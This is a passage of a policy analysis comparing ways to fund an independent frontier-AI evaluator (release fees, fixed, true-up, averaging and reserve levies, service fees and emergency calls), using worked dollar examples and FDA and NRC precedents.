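|---|---|---|---|
| Release fee | Never | Only through lost releases | At once, by far too much |
| Fixed levy | Never | At once | Never |
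| True-up levy | After one year | At once | After one year |
| Averaging levy | Never | At once | After one year, fully after three |
| Reserve levy | After one year | At once | After one year, fully after two |

Suppose first that the best models pass nearly all the old tests by year three, so the tests no longer distinguish between models. The evaluator has to build harder ones, which raises its standing cost from $60 million to $90 million a year. With the same releases as before, year three now costs $98 million and year four costs $116 million.

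The averaging levy ends year four $62.7 million short, nearly as much as the fixed levy's $68 million, because it counts releases and the number of releases hasn't changed. The true-up and reserve levies both rise to $98 million in year four, a year after the cost went up. At the end of year four, the true-up levy is still $36 million short and the reserve levy $23.7 million short. An evaluator that couldn't borrow would probably balance its accounts by not building the new tests, which would make its results less meaningful each year.

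*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund test production as a public good, on a scale that matches the rate of model improvement. Writing that into a levy formula would require a reliable price for each step of improvement, which nobody has. A yearly review of the standing cost would be simpler. If an outside body had raised the planned cost by $30 million before year three, all four levies could have risen in time. Most of the delay therefore comes from leaving the plan at $80 million.

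Next, suppose the standing cost stays at $60 million and one developer leaves after year two. If the law sets the total, the levies adjust as soon as the evaluator sends the next bills. Under the fixed levy, each of the other four developers pays $20 million instead of $16 million. Under the true-up levy, each pays $23.5 million in year three instead of $18.8 million, because they also cover the departed developer's share of the shortfall from year two. If the law instead set the charge at $16 million per firm, the fixed levy would raise only $64 million and would never recover the difference.

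Under the release fee, the effect of a developer leaving depends on which models it would have released. If those were two of the eight models in year three and five of the 26 in year four, the evaluator loses $28 million in fees and saves $7 million in testing costs.

Developers could leave much more easily if payment were optional. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers, with an opt-in industry fee to help pay for the auditors. If five firms opted in to share $80 million and one withdrew, each remaining firm's charge would rise from $16 million to $20 million. A second withdrawal would raise it to $26.7 million and a third to $40 million, so every departure would give the remaining firms a stronger reason to leave. A mandatory levy avoids this unless firms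 stop developing frontier models.

The last change is easier to see without the ups and downs. Suppose there are 20 releases in each of the first two years and 40 in every year after that, so the cost settles at $100 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Design | Charge in year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Balance after year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release fee | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | +240 |
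| Fixed levy | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | -80 |
| True-up levy | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | -20 |
| Averaging levy | 80 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 100 | -40 |
| Reserve levy | 80 | 93.8 | 100 | 100 | -7.7 |

The averaging levy reaches the right amount in year six, but it never collects what it missed on the way. The total shortfall after a lasting increase is:

total shortfall = first year's shortfall × (years in the average + 1) / 2

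A three-year average would leave the evaluator $40 million short ($20 million times two), and a ten-year average like the FDA's would leave it $110 million short. A slow average does the FDA less harm because the agency uses it to divide a revenue target that it sets separately. A ten-year average would be a poor basis for the target itself in an industry where the number of releases rose 71% in one year.

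The averaging and reserve levies work better together. The average raises the regular charge, and the top-up collects the remaining shortfall. After releases double, the combined levy would charge $100.5 million in year four and $106.7 million in each of the next two years, which would bring the reserve back to its floor by the end of year six. The combined levy is less steady when there is no lasting change in releases. In the original four years it would charge $92.5 million in year three and $76.3 million in year four, which comes close to the true-up's pattern of charging most in the quiet year.

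These figures assume that the evaluator can always buy another evaluation for $1 million. In practice, an office staffed for 20 evaluations might be unable to do 40 at any price for a year or two, so it would have a queue even if the money arrived on time.

### The argument for separating the levy from releases

All the levies avoid charging for individual releases. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

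1. An evaluator needs staff, secure computers and working tests before a model arrives.
2. It owes the cost of these whether or not any particular release goes ahead.
3. It should cover that cost with income that one developer can't remove by delaying or cancelling a model.
4. It also shouldn't profit from each release, because it would then have a stake in there being more of them.
5. So developers should pay the standing cost as firms, regardless of how many models they release.

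The Institute for Security and Technology supports the first premise in its analysis of a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with testing, so CAISI would need the staff and tools beforehand. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, also cite reports that developers give evaluators very little time, which would make it impractical to start hiring when a model appears.

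One way around this is to hire outside evaluators for each job. Kalkar and colleagues propose a mandatory pooled fund that would choose evaluators through bids and pay them. The fund would have few standing costs of its own, but the outside firms would still need spare staff for busy quarters and would charge for them. If the fund didn't guarantee them work, they might not keep those staff. The second premise therefore still holds, although some of the cost moves into the evaluators' prices.

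The third premise has the best evidence. In its 2017 renewal, the FDA abolished fees on supplements and replaced two older yearly fees with the program fee. It also moved more of its revenue target onto that fee, which it described as more predictable and stable. Application fees have since missed their share of the target by as much as 39% in a year, while program fees have stayed within about 6% of theirs.

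Even a modest dependence on application fees can harm a regulator. During the pandemic, the FDA's fee revenue fell substantially, probably because companies delayed their applications. The agency responded by scaling back its capacity planning, according to Pink Sheet's *As Pandemic Delays Reduce PDUFA Revenues, US FDA Slows Fee-Related Spending*. It therefore spent less on forecasting its workload at a time when the workload had become harder to forecast.

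The FDA's experience only partly applies to an AI levy, because its program fees come from more than 2,800 products. If five firms pay equal shares, one missed payment costs the evaluator $16 million, as much as four cancelled releases under the release fee. A levy therefore carries fewer but larger risks. It is still worthwhile if the law makes it an enforceable debt, since the evaluator can sue a firm that hasn't paid but can't collect a fee on a model that was never released.

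The fourth premise is plausible but untested. At $4 million per release, the evaluator gains $3 million each time, so it has a reason to treat a small update as a new model. If developers paid only on release, the evaluator would lose its whole fee when a finding stopped a model. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose clients could go elsewhere for a better rating. A single official evaluator could not lose clients to a rival, so the pressure on it would be weaker.

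The conclusion covers only the standing cost. It doesn't settle whether developers should pay separately for the $1 million that each evaluation adds, or how firms should share the standing cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to models or uses. That argument is about whom to regulate, but such a law would also simplify billing, because a list of five firms changes less often than a list of their models.

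A levy on firms can still follow the pace of development. Under the Tech Policy Press proposal, companies would contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. At that rate, the five developers would need to invest a combined $160 billion for the levy to raise $80 million. If their spending then grew by half, the levy would raise $120 million, which would cover the more expensive tests in the example even if the number of releases stayed the same. The match would be a coincidence, though, and income would fall if developers built fewer data centres, even in a year when they released many models. A developer that rents its computers would also pay little.

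Congress could instead make the workload depend less on releases. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Five developers would need ten assessments a year, on dates known in advance. Each assessment would cover an average of 3.4 releases in the example's busiest year and 0.8 in its quietest, so the hours of work would still vary. A model released just after an assessment could be in use for almost six months before the next one, unless the law required a separate test before release.

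### Do frequent releasers get a subsidy?

They do under an equal levy. Suppose the five developers release 14, 8, 6, 4 and 2 of the 34 models in year two. The table shows what each would owe, in millions of dollars. To make the last two columns comparable, both collect exactly the year's cost:

| Developer | Releases | $4m per release | Equal levy | $12m levy plus $1m per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
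| A | 14 | 56 | 18.8 | 26 |
| B | 8 | 32 | 18.8 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 24 | 18.8 | 18 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 18.8 | 16 |
| E | 2 | 8 | 18.8 | 14 |
| Total | 34 | 136 | 94 | 94 |

Under the equal levy, A pays $7.2 million less than it would if each developer covered its own testing, and E pays $4.8 million more. E can fairly object to that, but it has a much weaker case against its $12 million share of the standing cost, because the evaluator needs secure premises and up-to-date tests to examine even one of E's models. The release fee instead overcharges A, billing it $56 million in a year when A's evaluations added $14 million to the evaluator's costs.

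The other objection is that a levy removes a reason for firms to limit what they submit. One more evaluation costs the developer nothing at the time. If the evaluator has a true-up, the developer pays a fifth of the extra $1 million the following year, and its competitors pay the rest. Developer A might then submit every minor variant for a full test, and E's one important model might have to wait.

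How serious this is depends on who decides what to test. If the law requires a test for every new frontier model, a developer can submit fewer models only by releasing fewer or by calling some of them updates. A release fee rewards this relabelling. At $4 million per release, A would save $28 million by calling half its releases updates. Some extra submissions are also welcome, because a developer that submits an early version may learn about a danger while it can still fix it.

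A price would help control the queue of optional submissions only if it were high enough to affect developers' decisions. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to skip a test to save $1 million. Briefly screening every model would control the queue better.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest another approach, in which fees take account of workload bands set in advance for model families, major changes and assessment complexity. A developer expecting one to three full evaluations might pay for a low band, and one expecting ten for a high band. The evaluator would get an early forecast from developers, who know their release plans best. Developers would have a reason to forecast too low, so those that exceeded their band would have to pay at least the full cost of the extra evaluations.

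The FDA itself hasn't settled the question. After dropping fees on supplements in 2017, it now proposes to bring some of them back.

### Adding a small service fee

In the example, a levy for the standing cost and a fee for the cost of each evaluation would together raise exactly what the evaluator spends each year ($80 million, $94 million, $68 million and $86 million), so its balance would stay at zero. If releases doubled, income would immediately rise by as much as costs. When a developer cancels a model before testing starts, the evaluator loses $1 million in fees and saves $1 million in costs, so its balance doesn't depend on the release.

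The NRC's split is similar. Service fees made up 23% of the total in its March proposal, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026), compared with 25% in a normal year of the example.

The fee should fall due when testing begins, so that the evaluator still gets paid if its findings stop the release. Charging the fee in stages would account for models that developers withdraw partway through testing. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying outside evaluators at milestones such as finishing data collection and submitting the final assessment, and a developer's fee could be due at the same points. Similarly, the FDA may refund part or all of the fee for a withdrawn application if its staff haven't done substantial work on it.

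A service fee doesn't help when the standing cost rises, and it depends on an accurate estimate of what an evaluation costs. If each evaluation turned out to cost $1.5 million, the evaluator would end the four years $44 million short. It could avoid most of that shortfall by billing for the work it actually did, as the NRC does.

### Measuring staff hours in place of releases

Counting releases gives a small update the same weight as a new model. Suppose 14 of the 34 releases in year two were updates that took 600 hours each instead of 3,000. At about $0.2 million per update, testing would cost $22.8 million instead of $34 million, and the fixed levy would fall only $2.8 million short. An averaging levy would still charge $84.7 million in year three if it counted releases, but $80.9 million if it used hours, which is much closer to what the evaluator needs for a normal year.

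Hours also include investigations that a release count would miss, but they leave out computing, which was a large cost in METR's investigation. A record of each case's direct cost, with hours and computing shown separately, would suit an AI evaluator better than either measure alone.

The drawback is that the body receiving the money also supplies the records, as with the FDA's capacity planning adjustment. FDA managers also decide how much of the formula's result to use. Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reported in October 2022 that the agency had overruled its formula every time except once. The adjustment added $11.7 million to the prescription-drug target for fiscal 2023, $23.9 million for 2024, $1.5 million for 2025 and nothing for 2026, according to the FDA's five-year plan. These additions never exceeded 1.7% of the target.

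Managers can reasonably overrule the formula when it would charge companies for reviewers the agency can't recruit, since the money would only add to the agency's reserve. But if they usually replace the formula's result with their own figure, payers can't predict the charge from the hours, and the regulator can't claim that the charge is automatic. An AI evaluator that wanted to keep this discretion should at least have to publish the formula's result next to the amount it chose, with its reasons.

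### An emergency call on payers

An emergency call would let the evaluator bill developers a second time during the year if it were about to run out of money. To cover the fixed levy's $14 million shortfall in year two, the second bill would be $2.8 million per developer. A true-up collects the same sum, but only after the models have gone untested or the evaluator has borrowed the money.

The evaluator has to issue the call well before the year ends. If it collects $80 million on the first day and spends $94 million evenly through the year, it runs out of money in week 45. To give developers 60 days to pay, it would have to bill them around week 36, after about 23 of the 34 releases. It would have to estimate how many more were coming, and it would owe developers a refund if it guessed too high.

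Several safeguards proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would suit an emergency call, though they don't propose one as such. They want the law to require payment in advance and to set rules beforehand for refilling the reserve, returning unused balances and handling insolvency. Their fund would keep a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. A public body would approve the budget and the fees. It could also approve each emergency call, since an evaluator that could bill developers again whenever it overspent would have little reason to keep to its budget.

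When one developer causes the extra work, an emergency call on all five seems unfair. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent review of a financial firm, and the firm pays for it. An AI evaluator could likewise charge the developer for an incident investigation and keep the emergency call for surges that no single developer caused. The developer should pay the evaluator rather than give the investigators credits, as OpenAI gave METR, because supplying the credits may let the developer limit how much they investigate.

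A call also works better as a backup to a reserve than as a substitute for one. Suppose a developer fails to pay its $16 million in the busy second year. The reserve levy would end that year $11.5 million short instead of $4.5 million in credit. A call could cover the shortfall by charging the other four developers $2.9 million each. If the law capped the call at 10% of a firm's levy, to protect developers from an open-ended liability, the four would owe $6.4 million in total. The evaluator would still be $5.1 million short and would have to postpone five or six evaluations until the following year.
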